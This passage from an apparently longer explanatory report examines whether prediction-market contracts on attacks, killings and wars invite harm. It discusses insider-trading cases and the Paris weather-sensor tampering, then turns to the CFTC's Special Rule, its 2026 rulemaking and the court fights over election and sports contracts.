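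Bubblemaps' co-founder said that luck alone could not explain such a record. That would clearly be right if the 80 bets were independent, but many of them probably depended on the same few events, because a single strike can settle contracts with several deadlines. If the accounts made only three separate predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, a guesser would get all three right one time in 1,000. If each of the 45,638 wallets that traded on a US strike in February had guessed this way, about 46 would have been right every time. An analyst who looked for the most successful accounts afterward would find some of those lucky ones. Inside knowledge is still the likelier explanation, because the nine accounts were linked and made so many long-shot bets, but proving it would take evidence of who owned the accounts and what they knew.

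Prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Northeastern University. Trading on secret information appears to be a recurring problem in these markets. Such trading is weaker evidence that people cause harm to win bets, because most people who know a secret cannot affect the event, and those who can usually have other reasons for acting.

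### Trading before terrorist attacks

Suspicions about trading before an attack predate today's prediction markets. After September 11, 2001, people were suspicious of bets against airline shares made in the days before the hijackings. US regulators investigated and found nothing improper, according to Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War*.

The most detailed recent claim concerns the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. Jackson and Mitts (2023), in *Trading on Terror?*, looked for unusual short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. They found that days before the attack, short selling in a New York-listed fund that tracks Israeli shares jumped far above its level in earlier crises, including the 2014 war in Gaza and the Covid-19 pandemic. Short selling also rose in dozens of companies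 listed in Tel Aviv. In American markets, they found no overall rise in short selling of Israeli companies, but a sharp increase in options that would expire just after the attack.

Traders normally sold few of the fund's shares short. In September 2023 the average was only 1,581 a day, according to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?*. Jackson and Mitts traced the jump to block trades, which are large single transactions, according to International Business Times' *Informed Short-sellers Profited Off Hamas Attack*. With so little short selling, one investment fund hedging its holdings could set a record without knowing anything about Hamas. Searching a fund, options and the shares of many companies also makes it easier to find something odd. The timing is still striking, but the trades are less unusual than the comparison with past crises suggests.

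The paper's best-known figure, that short sellers had made 3.2 billion shekels (about $865 million) on Bank Leumi, Israel's largest bank, was 100 times too high. Mitts acknowledged a currency error and updated the paper. The corrected profit would be about 32 million shekels, or less than $9 million. Traders did sell 4.43 million Leumi shares short between September 15 and October 5, as Fox Business' *Hamas possibly reaped massive financial windfall in bets against Israeli stocks* reported. Israel's securities regulator acknowledged the short selling but said it had detected no suspicious trading on the exchange before the attack.

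The Tel Aviv exchange's head of trading, Yaniv Pagot, called the study seriously flawed and thought traders linked to terrorists could not make such large trades undetected, according to Future of Capitalism (2023). The exchange has an obvious interest in saying so, but Jackson and Mitts themselves say they cannot link the trades to particular people or identify the information behind them.

Even if someone traded on knowledge of the attack, that would not show that anyone attacked Israel to make money. Jackson and Mitts suggest only that profits from the trades may have helped pay for the attack, and nobody has traced such a payment or identified an account holder.

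### A weather sensor in Paris

The clearest sign of settlement tampering comes from a weather bet. In April 2026, Polymarket used a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport to settle its contracts on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, the sensor's reading rose suddenly and then quickly fell. A trader who had bet $119 that the temperature on April 15 would pass the equivalent of 64°F made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The contracts therefore cost about half a cent each.

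Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the rise, and that the bet was 20 times the size of the trader's usual one. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Forum users guessed that someone had held a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer to the sensor. According to DL News, the French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a police complaint, which it said was based on "physical findings" and the sensor's data.

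This is good evidence that somebody tampered with the sensor, but police have not publicly identified the culprit, who may not have been the trader. Total betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract in April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), so several people may have known or guessed what was coming. Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget Airport but did not cancel the suspicious contracts or refund the losers, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

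The Paris scheme was profitable with about 21,500 contracts, roughly a twentieth of the number that Van Dyke allegedly bought. Even a market with very little trading can make such a scheme worthwhile, because a lighter costs almost nothing and warming a thermometer seems a minor offense. A ban on harmful-event contracts would not have prevented it, because a warm day in April is not a harmful event.

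But falsifying the source used to settle a contract on a harmful event, such as a company's status page or an official death count, will often be easier than causing the harm. That would spare the intended victims, though a false report of an attack or a power failure can also cause panic and losses.

The source that settles a bet can also be a person. During the war with Iran, traders threatened a journalist whose accurate report had put their bet at risk, according to The Online Citizen. One message read, "You're going to make us lose $900,000", and the senders said they would spend more than that to "finish" the journalist. They included details about the journalist's family and its movements. The Online Citizen's article is an argument against these markets and gives few details, so it is weaker evidence than a court record. If it is accurate, though, people have already done harm to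 win an event contract, since threatening someone's family is a harm whether or not the report changes. The case would also show that the danger extends beyond traders who hold Yes contracts when a disaster strikes, because the losing side may target anyone whose word can settle a large bet.

### What so few cases can show

In each of the best-documented cases, investigators had a conspicuous clue to start from. Sergej W. bought options on the day of the bombing, Van Dyke bet shortly before a famous raid, and the Paris sensor's readings differed from those of nearby sensors. A careful trader could spread purchases over many accounts and start a fire that looks accidental. If investigators caught one attacker in ten, a single known case would suggest about ten real ones. Nobody knows the true proportion, so we can't estimate the total from the number of known cases.

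Treating every suspicious trade as a hidden crime would be the opposite mistake. The airline trades of 2001 looked incriminating until regulators examined them, and correcting the arithmetic cut the estimated profit on the Bank Leumi trades by 99%.

Even a record with no attempts to cause harm would not rule out a serious risk. Suppose that 1,000 harmful-event contracts have settled, that nobody tried to cause any of the events, and that investigators would have caught anyone who did. If each contract had a 0.3% chance of provoking an attempt, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, 10,000 contracts would lead to about 30 attempts. Exchanges now add event contracts by the thousand, though most have nothing to do with harm.

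Prediction markets have also changed too quickly for their past to be a good guide. The CFTC first registered one as an exchange in 2004, but by Gayed's estimate, trading in October 2026 alone was nearly five times the CFTC's total for all of 2025. Twenty years without a known attack for profit would therefore be evidence mostly about markets too small to reward one. Hanson found no profitable saboteur in the stock market, which is some reassurance, but a saboteur there has to guess, as the Dortmund bomber did incorrectly, how investors will react.

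The kinds of misconduct seen so far are more informative than the number of cases. The acts found around prediction markets are trading on a secret, warming a sensor and sending a threat, all of which cost much less than blowing up a bus. The formula predicts this, because the profit from a small market can cover the cost of a cheap act. Even if the markets stopped growing, costlier acts could become worthwhile if they became cheaper or harder to trace.

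## What does US law forbid?

Bombing a bus or threatening a journalist is a crime whether or not anyone has bet on the result. US derivatives law applies before any such act, to the contracts that could make it profitable. The main provision on these contracts is the Special Rule, which Congress added to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis.

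The Special Rule lets the CFTC refuse an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything unlawful under federal or state law. The agency may add similar activities by regulation, but had not done so as of June 2026. The rule forbids nothing until the agency refuses a contract. After that, registered exchanges may not list the contract, and registered clearinghouses, which guarantee the payments, may not accept it. The rule does not reach offshore platforms, so they may go on offering contracts that the agency would refuse, as noted in an article on Mondo Visione supporting the June proposal.

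Congress left contracts on assassinations to the CFTC's judgment, though it could have banned them outright. In the same act, it barred exchanges from listing any futures on box-office receipts. That ban passed in July 2010, a month after the CFTC approved contracts on a film's opening-weekend revenue.

Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the Special Rule, told the Senate in 2010 that it should stop markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events". In an April 2026 letter to the CFTC, Lincoln argued that contracts referring directly to particular terrorist acts, assassinations of named people or military operations should be illegal, but that contracts that help people manage real economic risks should not.

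### Three findings before a refusal

In its June proposal, the CFTC read the Special Rule as requiring three findings: that the contract is an event contract of the kind the provision covers, that it involves an enumerated activity, and that it is contrary to the public interest. A contract on a war can therefore stay on the market if the agency never finds it contrary to the public interest. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes the final rule as a two-step test, which leaves out the first finding.

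The first finding still keeps some contracts that profit from harm outside the Special Rule. The rule applies to "excluded commodities", a statutory term that covers interest rates, currencies, share indexes and many kinds of event. However, the CFTC reads the rule as leaving out changes in the level of a financial measure such as an exchange rate or a share index. On that reading, the rule doesn't cover a contract on whether a share index will fall 10% this month, even if a terrorist attack might cause the fall. The rule also doesn't cover oil-price contracts, whether or not they involve war, because a change in the price of crude oil is not an excluded commodity.

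The CFTC had to correct a cross-reference in the statute to reach this reading. In the Special Rule, Congress referred to "section 1a(2)(i)" of the act, a section that does not exist. The agency assumes that Congress meant section 1a(19)(i), which lists the financial measures.

Under the clause on events in the same definitions, an event counts as an excluded commodity only if it is beyond the control of the parties to the contract. Someone who buys contracts on an outage and then causes it breaks that condition. But an exchange lists a contract before it knows who will buy it, so the condition does little to stop an attacker. It does suggest that Congress had in mind events that traders could not influence.

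### From a ban on paper to case-by-case review

The CFTC put the Special Rule into effect in 2011 with Rule 40.11, the ban by subject described earlier. Its wording is stricter than the statute's because exchanges "shall not list" such contracts, and it does not mention a public-interest finding. The law firm Cahill (2026) notes that the agency did not define the subjects either, and that nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

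The agency has prohibited contracts under the Special Rule only twice, in 2012 and 2023, both times for contracts on elections. A federal court threw out the second order in 2024. In March 2021, the exchange ErisX withdrew its request to list contracts on National Football League games a day before the deadline for a decision. A commissioner later disclosed that the staff had already drafted an order against them. No order has dealt with a contract on a killing, an attack or a war, so there is no precedent on the contracts that worry people most. The reason is probably that registered exchanges have mostly avoided those subjects, as Kalshi says it does.

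In June the CFTC argued that Rule 40.11 had never worked as an automatic ban. Both orders explicitly found that the contracts were contrary to the public interest, although the rule's text did not require such a finding. The CFTC also argued that an automatic ban would violate the statute, because Congress wrote that the agency "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest, which implies that it may also decide otherwise.

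Others read the law differently. The Pechenga Band of Indians, a California tribe, told the CFTC that the statute itself bars these contracts and that the 2011 text should stay. Eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, asked for categorical bans on contracts about elections, war, military actions, terrorism and sports. The trading firm Susquehanna asked the agency to replace "shall not" with a power to refuse individual contracts.

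The CFTC is probably right that "may" does not mean "must". The text of the statute doesn't settle whether the agency can use that discretion to declare in advance that every contract on an assassination is contrary to the public interest, as it proposed in 2024. Under its current chairman, Michael Selig, the agency holds that it must wait until particular contracts are submitted, because Congress gave it the power "in connection with the listing" of contracts. But Congress also let the agency decide by regulation that other activities are contrary to the public interest, and it would be odd if the agency could condemn a new subject in advance but not assassination. One could reply that Congress mentioned regulations only for new subjects and must have wanted individual decisions for the subjects already listed in the statute.

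The CFTC withdrew the 2024 proposal in February 2026, citing state actions against prediction markets and lawsuits over its authority. According to the law firm Katten, the next proposal grew out of a staff advisory on easily manipulated contracts and a formal request for comments. The request, published on March 16, drew about 3,500 responses, about 300 of them detailed. The agency issued the new proposal on June 10 and approved the final rule on December 4.

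The final rule keeps the central parts of the June proposal. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), it has the same settlement-based test for when a contract involves an activity, essentially the same definition of gaming, the same review timetable and the same default when the CFTC does nothing. The agency still holds that no subject is automatically off limits, but its language on violence changed slightly. In June it considered contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war "highly likely" to be contrary to the public interest, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. It now expects to refuse contracts that settle directly on those subjects in the overwhelming majority of cases.

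The new rule cannot take effect before early February 2027 because of the 60-day delay after publication, so the 2011 text applies until then. An exchange that listed a war contract in January would have to certify compliance with a rule under which it "shall not" list one. However, the agency interprets that rule as making the contract illegal only after a finding against it.

The new rule may also face a challenge in court. In a July 2026 letter on behalf of 44 states, the Ohio Attorney General (2026) argued that the proposal was arbitrary and that the CFTC had no statutory authority for it. If a court set the new rule aside, the 2011 text would presumably apply again.

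### When does a contract "involve" war or crime?

Under the new rule, a contract involves an activity if its settlement depends on "an occurrence, extent of an occurrence, or contingency in the activity". Selig said in June that the aim was "clear criteria", according to WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

A contract that pays if an armed group attacks a government building in Baghdad this month involves terrorism or war, because the attack itself settles the contract. Another contract might pay if oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, drop below a certain level. That contract appears to fall outside the Special Rule because it settles on a measure of shipping, which is lawful trade, even though war is the most likely cause of a steep drop.

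It is less clear whether the Special Rule covers a contract on whether a named executive will be convicted of fraud. Fraud is unlawful, but the contract settles on a verdict, which is a lawful act by a court, so the wording of the test seems to put the contract outside the rule. Someone could still argue that the rule applies because a conviction is the official finding that a fraud took place. The incentives support keeping the contract outside the rule, because nobody can win this bet by committing a fraud.

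The 2011 text would probably have covered all three contracts, since each "relates to" war or crime. The CFTC's 2023 order also took a broad view, holding that "involve" could cover contracts with looser connections to a listed activity and that the agency should judge each contract as a whole. The agency reasoned that because many states ban betting on elections, buying an election contract was itself an unlawful activity. By that logic, a contract could count as involving unlawful activity because of the purchase alone, whereas the new test considers only the event.

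The settlement test tracks the incentive to do harm fairly well. If a contract pays only when an attack happens, anyone who wants to force a win has to arrange an attack. But the test misses contracts like the one on Hormuz, where violence is one of several ways to win. A person who could frighten tankers out of the strait with a few mines or drones would collect on that contract. That is far too hard for most people, but the test does not distinguish a shipping measure that only a navy could move from one that depends on a single unguarded bridge. The agency would have to use its other powers to deal with the second.

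### Neutral wording

An exchange can write a question about a violent event without mentioning violence. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the Venezuela raid, bought contracts titled "Maduro Out by January 31, 2026?". Maduro could have left office by resigning, but he lost it because American forces seized him.

The settlement test can be read in two ways for a contract on Maduro leaving office. If the test considers only the event named in the contract, the contract falls outside the Special Rule, because leaving office is not an act of war. If it also considers what caused that event, the contract falls inside the rule, because a military raid determined the settlement. The second reading is closer to what happened but is hard to use, because the CFTC has to classify a contract within days of its listing, when nobody knows how the leader will leave office. The first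 is easier to apply, but it lets an exchange list something close to an assassination market as long as the title refers to leaving office.

Whether a contract calls for review therefore depends on the events its terms count, not its title. A version on whether US forces would capture Maduro by January 31 would settle on a military operation and plainly call for review. A version that paid only if he resigned or lost an election would still cover the political question, but a soldier on the raid would have nothing to win by holding Yes.

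The second version also needs a clause on how the contract settles if the leader dies. Suppose traders think a leader is about to resign, so Yes costs 80 cents and No costs 20. If an assassin kills the leader and the contract settles as No, everyone who bought No at 20 cents collects $1. Excluding death from the Yes side only moves the reward to the No side. An exchange can avoid most of this by settling the contract at the last price before the death, so neither side gains much. Even then, a rumor of a plot could move the price before the killing, and a killer who had sold in time would keep the profit.

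### What counts against a contract

If a contract involves an enumerated activity, the CFTC weighs it against a list of factors. As EconoTimes sets them out, the agency will consider:

- the contract's value for hedging and price discovery
- weaknesses in how it settles
- the risk of manipulation or market disruption
- the possible misuse of confidential information
- the burden on the exchange's own compliance staff.

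No single factor is decisive, and the agency weighs them together. The June proposal also had separate factors for each group of subjects, including one group for terrorism, assassination and war.

The cases described earlier closely match this list. The heated thermometer in Paris exposed a weakness in settlement, and Van Dyke's alleged trades would be a misuse of confidential information. Exchanges do some policing themselves. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that one closed two cases against its own members for trading on nonpublic information before the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory in February. But an exchange can question a trader only if it can link the account to a person, and it has no power to conduct searches.

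These general factors concern how well a market works, not whether it is wrong to profit from a death, which seemed to be the concern behind Lincoln's phrase "devastating events." The agency would still strongly expect to refuse a well-run contract on a war, with reliable settlement and few insiders, but the general factors alone would not justify refusing it.

The first factor is also weaker than it used to be. The 2012 and 2023 orders brought back a version of the economic test that exchanges had to meet before 2000. In June the CFTC rejected that approach and called the 2012 reasoning incorrect. The agency said it had never used the economic test to prohibit a futures contract, and it interpreted the Special Rule as a different standard that requires it to find that a contract is harmful. Failing to name a business that would hedge with its contract is no longer enough for an exchange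 to lose.

In June, the CFTC was more willing to accept contracts on crime rates than on single crimes because rates are harder to manipulate. Suppose a city has about 10,000 burglaries a year and a contract pays if next year's total passes 10,500. A burglar who broke into 100 extra houses would raise the count by about 1%, risk arrest 100 times and usually still lose the bet.

The difference can shrink as the deadline approaches. If the count stood at 10,499 on December 30, two burglaries would decide the bet. Traders would rarely know the count that precisely, because police figures usually come out late, but a clerk who compiles them might. That clerk could also win without any burglary, by reclassifying two thefts. An exchange could reduce both risks by ending trading well before the period closes and by raising the payout in small steps as the count rises, so that no single crime is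 worth much.

According to CoinLab, the final rule makes a similar distinction in sports, treating broad outcomes differently from individual actions in a game, which one player can more easily arrange. Counting over a longer period does not help war contracts in the same way. A contract on the number of soldiers killed in a year settles on the "extent" of a war, so it involves war and the expectation of refusal applies, however large the number is. Scale would still matter in weighing the factors, since a private trader can hardly change a national death toll.

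### Ninety days, and then silence

An exchange that certifies its own contract can list it on the next business day. The CFTC has 10 days from the listing to open a review. It opens the review by identifying in writing the contract, the enumerated activity and the factors that concern it, and the remaining deadlines run from then.

| By day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Director of Market Oversight | Sends the exchange written concerns |
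| 30 | Exchange | May respond with changes or safeguards |
| 60 | Director, with the General Counsel's agreement | May send a recommendation to the Commission |
| 70 | Exchange | May answer the recommendation |
| 90 | Commission | May prohibit the contract |

The Commission can extend the review only if the exchange requests or agrees to an extension. If the Commission issues no order by the end of the review, the contract stays listed.

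Trading can continue while the CFTC reviews a contract. The agency may ask the exchange to suspend the contract, but it believes the statute gives it no power to require this, and the exchange that received such a request in January 2025 declined. In June the agency acknowledged that some contracts contrary to the public interest would trade during their reviews, and called this the "inevitable result" of the statute. If the agency prohibited a contract, the exchange would close out traders' positions.

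The process is too slow for many harmful-event contracts. If an exchange listed a contract on March 2, 2027, a review might begin on March 12 and an order might come on June 10, so any contract with a deadline before June 10 could expire first. Polymarket's question about an American strike on Iran had 23 versions with different dates in February 2026 alone. Van Dyke allegedly bought his contracts over four days and won on the fifth. Even if a registered exchange had listed that contract on the day of his first purchase and the CFTC had opened a review immediately, the raid would have come well before the agency's first letter was due.

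The June proposal partly addresses the many versions by letting the agency review similar contracts together and issue one order for the group. The agency expected exchanges to stop submitting similar contracts after such an order. But an exchange could apparently still list a new version with a new date, and the agency would have to open another review.

Within the 10-day window, the staff have to notice a troubling contract and the Commission has to put its reasons in writing. Exchanges added six or seven event contracts per working day in 2025, and the number has been growing. A contract on a prime minister's departure might look harmless during the 10 days and become a bet on an assassination months later, after a war has begun. The timetable seems to leave no way to open a review at that point.

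People who want a stricter rule object most strongly to contracts staying on the market by default. Under the 2011 text, the Commission had to end a review with an order approving or disapproving the contract. Under the new rule, it can keep a contract on the market by doing nothing, and nobody has to sign a statement that a bet on a war serves the public. Prohibiting a contract takes much more work. The June proposal required written findings that weigh the factors and explain any departure from earlier decisions. A commission that is busy, divided or friendly to the industry will find it easiest to let the 90 days run out.

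The CFTC gave several reasons for this arrangement in June. An order against a contract ends its trading, wastes what the exchange spent on compliance, and removes any value it had for hedging or information. Traders may also have relied on the contract. The CFTC therefore wanted to give the exchange a full hearing before acting, and thought the exchange's replies would improve its decisions. It defended the default by arguing that dropping the duty to issue approvals would streamline the process, and that exchanges need certainty when the CFTC takes no action.

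These reasons are persuasive for a contract on a football score or a film award, where a mistaken refusal loses something of value and a mistaken approval does little harm. They are much weaker for contracts on terrorism, assassination and war. The Commission expects to refuse nearly all of those, so it can't believe that refusing them usually destroys much of value. The word "may" in the statute also doesn't require that a contract be allowed when the Commission says nothing. For these three subjects, the Commission could have kept its duty to issue an order approving or refusing each contract. It could still have approved a contract, but the commissioners would have had to give reasons that the public, Congress and a court could examine.

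The default's effect depends on who runs the agency. A commission that wanted to block a war contract could announce on the first day that it expected to refuse it, and most exchanges would probably withdraw the contract, as ErisX did with its football contracts. A reluctant commission could have ignored the 2011 duty as well, although the old rule at least made that failure visible. The review opened in January 2025 ended without any order against the contracts.

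### Duties that do not depend on the subject

Besides the Special Rule, the Commodity Exchange Act requires an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" and to watch trading for attempts to manipulate prices or disrupt settlement. If the CFTC thinks an exchange has certified a contract falsely, it can suspend the listing while it pursues the matter. It can also bring an enforcement action against the exchange.

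The Special Rule does not include the power to suspend. That power would suit a contract whose outcome one person can decide, because the agency would not have to wait 90 days or show that the contract involves an enumerated activity. This matters for computer network outages, which may or may not involve a crime. But the agency describes its authority here as limited, and to prove a false certification it must show that the contract is easy to manipulate. An exchange will dispute that for any event that nobody has yet manipulated.

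The duty also covers contracts on harmless subjects. A bet on tomorrow's temperature involves none of the enumerated activities, but an exchange that settles the bet using one thermometer beside a public road would have trouble certifying that nobody can warm the thermometer to change the reading.

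## What have the courts decided?

No court has decided whether the CFTC can refuse a contract on a killing, an attack or a war. Exchanges have instead gone to court over election and sports contracts. Those cases matter for harmful events because Congress put war, assassination and gaming in the same list, so a judge who interprets the list for an election contract also interprets it for an assassination contract.

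### The fight over election contracts

In April 2012 the CFTC refused to let the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex) list contracts on which party would control Congress and who would win the presidency. The agency classed them as gaming because some state laws treat betting on elections as gambling. It also found that businesses could not realistically hedge with them, and that they could give traders a financial reason to vote for a particular candidate. That incentive was weak because one vote hardly ever decides an election, but people have the same concern about assassination markets. Nadex did not sue, so no court tested the agency's reasoning for more than a decade.

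In September 2023 the CFTC issued a similar order against Kalshi's contracts on which party would control the House and the Senate. Kalshi sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the case depended on the meaning of "involve" and "gaming". The agency argued that buying a contract can itself be the listed activity, so a bet on an election involves both gaming and unlawful activity. Kalshi replied that "involve" refers to the event the contract is about, and that an election is neither a crime nor a game.

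Kalshi's best argument was that "involve" should refer to the event for every subject on the list. Nobody commits terrorism, assassination or war by buying a contract, so for those three subjects it can only mean that. It would be strange for the same verb to mean something else for the other subjects. The CFTC's reading also gave the agency too much power. Some states define gambling as staking money on almost any uncertain event, so even a contract on rainfall could have counted as unlawful activity.

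Judge Jia Cobb ruled for Kalshi in September 2024 and threw out the order. According to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets*, Cobb read "involve" to mean "the event being offered and traded" and found that the contracts were unrelated to any game. She did not decide whether election contracts were contrary to the public interest, because that question arises only for contracts that involve a listed activity.

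The CFTC appealed and asked the appeals court to keep the contracts off the market in the meantime. In October 2024 the court declined, because the agency had not shown that trading during the appeal would cause irreparable harm. Kalshi opened trading before that year's election, and the agency dropped the appeal in May 2025. As a result, the leading decision on the Special Rule comes from a single trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it. The decision matters mainly because the CFTC wrote much the same reading of "involve" into its new rule.

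Under Cobb's reading, the agency can refuse a contract on an assassination because of the assassination itself, even if the exchange argues that its customers are merely buying a financial product. But Cobb rejected the agency's broader reading, which would have let it refuse a contract on a payment-network outage simply because some state bans betting on uncertain events. Instead, the agency would have to show that the outage described in the contract is itself a crime.

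### Can states forbid what the CFTC allows?

Most of the later cases concern sports. Kalshi began listing contracts on games in January 2025, and in March Nevada and New Jersey ordered it to stop under their gambling laws. Kalshi sued both states, arguing that the Commodity Exchange Act preempts (overrides) state law by giving the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on registered exchanges. The act defines swaps to include contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

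On April 6, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for Kalshi in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty*. The majority reasoned that a game has financial consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local communities, so a contract on it is a swap. It also defined the subject of the federal law narrowly, as trading on registered exchanges and not gambling in general. That made it easier to find that Congress had taken over the whole subject, because Congress had created the CFTC in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state rules. The decision was preliminary, so Kalshi needed only a reasonable chance of winning, which in that court can be less than even.

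On August 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*. The three judges agreed with Kalshi that federal law displaces state regulation of swaps on registered exchanges, but they found that sports contracts are probably not swaps. They reasoned that, in ordinary speech, a team's victory is the outcome of an event and not an event. They also required an event to be inherently connected with a financial consequence, since almost anything can affect somebody's income. They added that if a bet on a game were a swap, every customer who placed one at a casino would be breaking federal law, which bars ordinary people from entering swaps outside a registered exchange.

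In its 2024 brief on election contracts, Kalshi had called a contract on a sporting event "the classic example" of one that involves gaming, and had said that Congress did not want sports betting on derivatives markets. The judges quoted the passage against Kalshi and agreed with it. They sent the dispute over Kalshi's election contracts in Nevada back to the trial court.

Two more appeals courts have since ruled against Kalshi. In September a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel let Ohio and Tennessee enforce their gambling laws. The judges held that sports contracts are not swaps, and that federal law would not shield them from state gambling law even if they were (Tupikova 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). In November a divided Fourth Circuit panel refused to protect Kalshi from Maryland's gambling law. The two judges in the majority gave different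 reasons (Tupikova, *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*), so that decision offers less guidance for other kinds of contract.

The CFTC has taken the exchanges' side. In its June proposal, it argued that Congress has been open about limiting the agency's authority when it wanted to. The act's definition of a commodity covers practically everything except onions and box-office receipts, and the agency argues that courts and states should not invent further exceptions. In October 2026 it also proposed a rule on its exclusive jurisdiction. It sued Utah late that month to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). It has also sued Louisiana over an attempt to shut down prediction markets there (The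 Defiant, *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling*, 2026).

By late August, about 20 states were in litigation over prediction markets (Levy, 2026, *Federal appeals court panel gives Nevada a win*, Associated Press). New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear its case in early September. Ohio, 38 other states, the District of Columbia and the National Football League supported the request (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Kalshi has urged the justices to refuse, arguing that lower courts should consider the CFTC's new rules first (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature*). The request was still pending when that article was published on December 8.

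The Court's choice of case could matter as much as its decision to take one. Garman warned in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* in September that one of the three petitions then before the Court would not let it decide whether the text of the act expressly displaces state law. The Third Circuit relied instead on forms of preemption that courts infer from a law's purpose and scope. A ruling limited to those forms could leave states and exchanges arguing over the text for years.

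### Could a state ban bets on deaths or attacks?

If a state made it a crime to offer its residents a contract on a death or an armed attack, a registered exchange that listed one anyway would probably win in court in the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. An attack on an oil port has clearer economic consequences than a football game, and the judges' own example of an event contract pays if an earthquake strikes a certain city. Only the CFTC could then stop the contract, which under the new rule stays on the market if the agency does nothing for 90 days.

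The states' victories over sports contracts would not necessarily help them ban contracts on harmful events. The Ninth Circuit's reasons for saying that a contract on a game's result is not a swap don't apply well to such events. An attack is plainly an event, and an outage at a payment network is closely tied to money. If a court found that a contract on either was a swap, the Ninth Circuit's reading of the act would give the CFTC exclusive authority over it on a registered exchange, so a state that could ban sports contracts might be unable to ban that one.

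The Ninth Circuit judges seem to have wanted to avoid a similar result for deaths. They imagined that Kalshi had certified a life-insurance contract and the CFTC had failed to remove it, and said they would not conclude that all 50 states had lost the power to regulate it. The example supports a state that wants to ban bets on deaths. But it starts from the CFTC's position that traditional insurance products are not swaps, and a bet by thousands of strangers on a foreign leader's death is not traditional insurance. The judges also used the example only to illustrate a point about sports, so later courts need not follow it.

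Until the new rule takes effect, states in the Ninth Circuit have another argument. The judges read the "shall not list" wording of the CFTC's 2011 rule as a prohibition, and rejected the agency's view that the contracts it covers are legal until the agency acts against them. They relied on this reading to deny Kalshi the protection of the Special Rule. The same sentence of the 2011 rule also names terrorism, assassination and war, so an exchange that listed an assassination contract in January 2027 would have trouble claiming federal protection in Nevada. The argument will be much weaker once the new text replaces the old.

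The Sixth Circuit's decision may help states the most. Its second conclusion, that federal law would not block state gambling laws even if sports contracts were swaps, does not depend on whether a contract is about a game or an attack. If other courts accepted it, states could apply their gambling laws to harmful-event contracts too. But the case was about sports betting, which states have regulated for generations, and a court might be less willing to let 50 states set different rules for contracts on war.

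Most contracts on wars and leaders' deaths trade on offshore platforms, which are a simpler case. Even the Third Circuit said that state law still applies to trades made outside registered exchanges. A state could therefore forbid its residents to buy an offshore contract on a president's death, however the Supreme Court rules on sports contracts.

Federal law may already forbid many of these purchases. Only institutions and very wealthy people who meet a legal test may enter swaps outside a registered exchange. If a contract on an airstrike is a swap, an ordinary American who buys one offshore breaks the law, as with any other swap. The broad definition of a swap that helps Kalshi against the states would therefore strengthen the case against its offshore rivals and their American customers.

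### The clause that excluded death

Traders have also sued Kalshi over how it settled a contract after a killing. Kalshi had listed contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader, with a clause that excluded death. When he died in the February 2026 attacks, Kalshi applied the clause and settled at the last price before his death. The traders had expected $1 for each Yes contract.

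The clause could greatly change how much a trader receives. If someone bought 1,000 Yes contracts at 30 cents and the last price before the death was 45 cents, they would receive $450 under the clause, a profit of $150. Without it, they would receive $1,000, a profit of $700. To win the $550 difference, the trader would have to persuade a court that the clause did not apply or was not part of the bargain, for example because Kalshi had not made it clear enough to buyers.

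Unlike the sports cases, these suits are disputes between an exchange and its customers, and judges can decide them without asking whether a contract on a leader's departure serves the public. The fight over federal authority does not necessarily keep them out of state courts. Even the Third Circuit, which gave the CFTC the broadest authority, read the act as preserving ordinary claims under state common law, the judge-made law that covers broken contracts.

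The outcome could still affect people's safety. A death clause is meant to stop anyone from winning a full payout by killing the person named. If a court ordered Kalshi to pay $1, it would restore that payout in the case the clause was written for, even if the settlement seemed unfair to traders who read only the title. A ruling that Kalshi hid the clause would do less damage, because exchanges could print such clauses beside the price.

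The CFTC wants these clauses to be explicit. According to Cahill, the June proposal said that any contract on a leader's departure must count only lawful exits, such as a resignation, an election defeat or a lawful removal, or the agency could treat it as a contract on assassination. This removes much of the doubt about neutrally worded contracts like the one on Maduro, but it makes clear terms more important, because the exchange needs the clause to hold up in a dispute and a trader who loses money to a well-hidden clause has a better claim than one who ignored a prominent one.

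### How could a court review the new rule?

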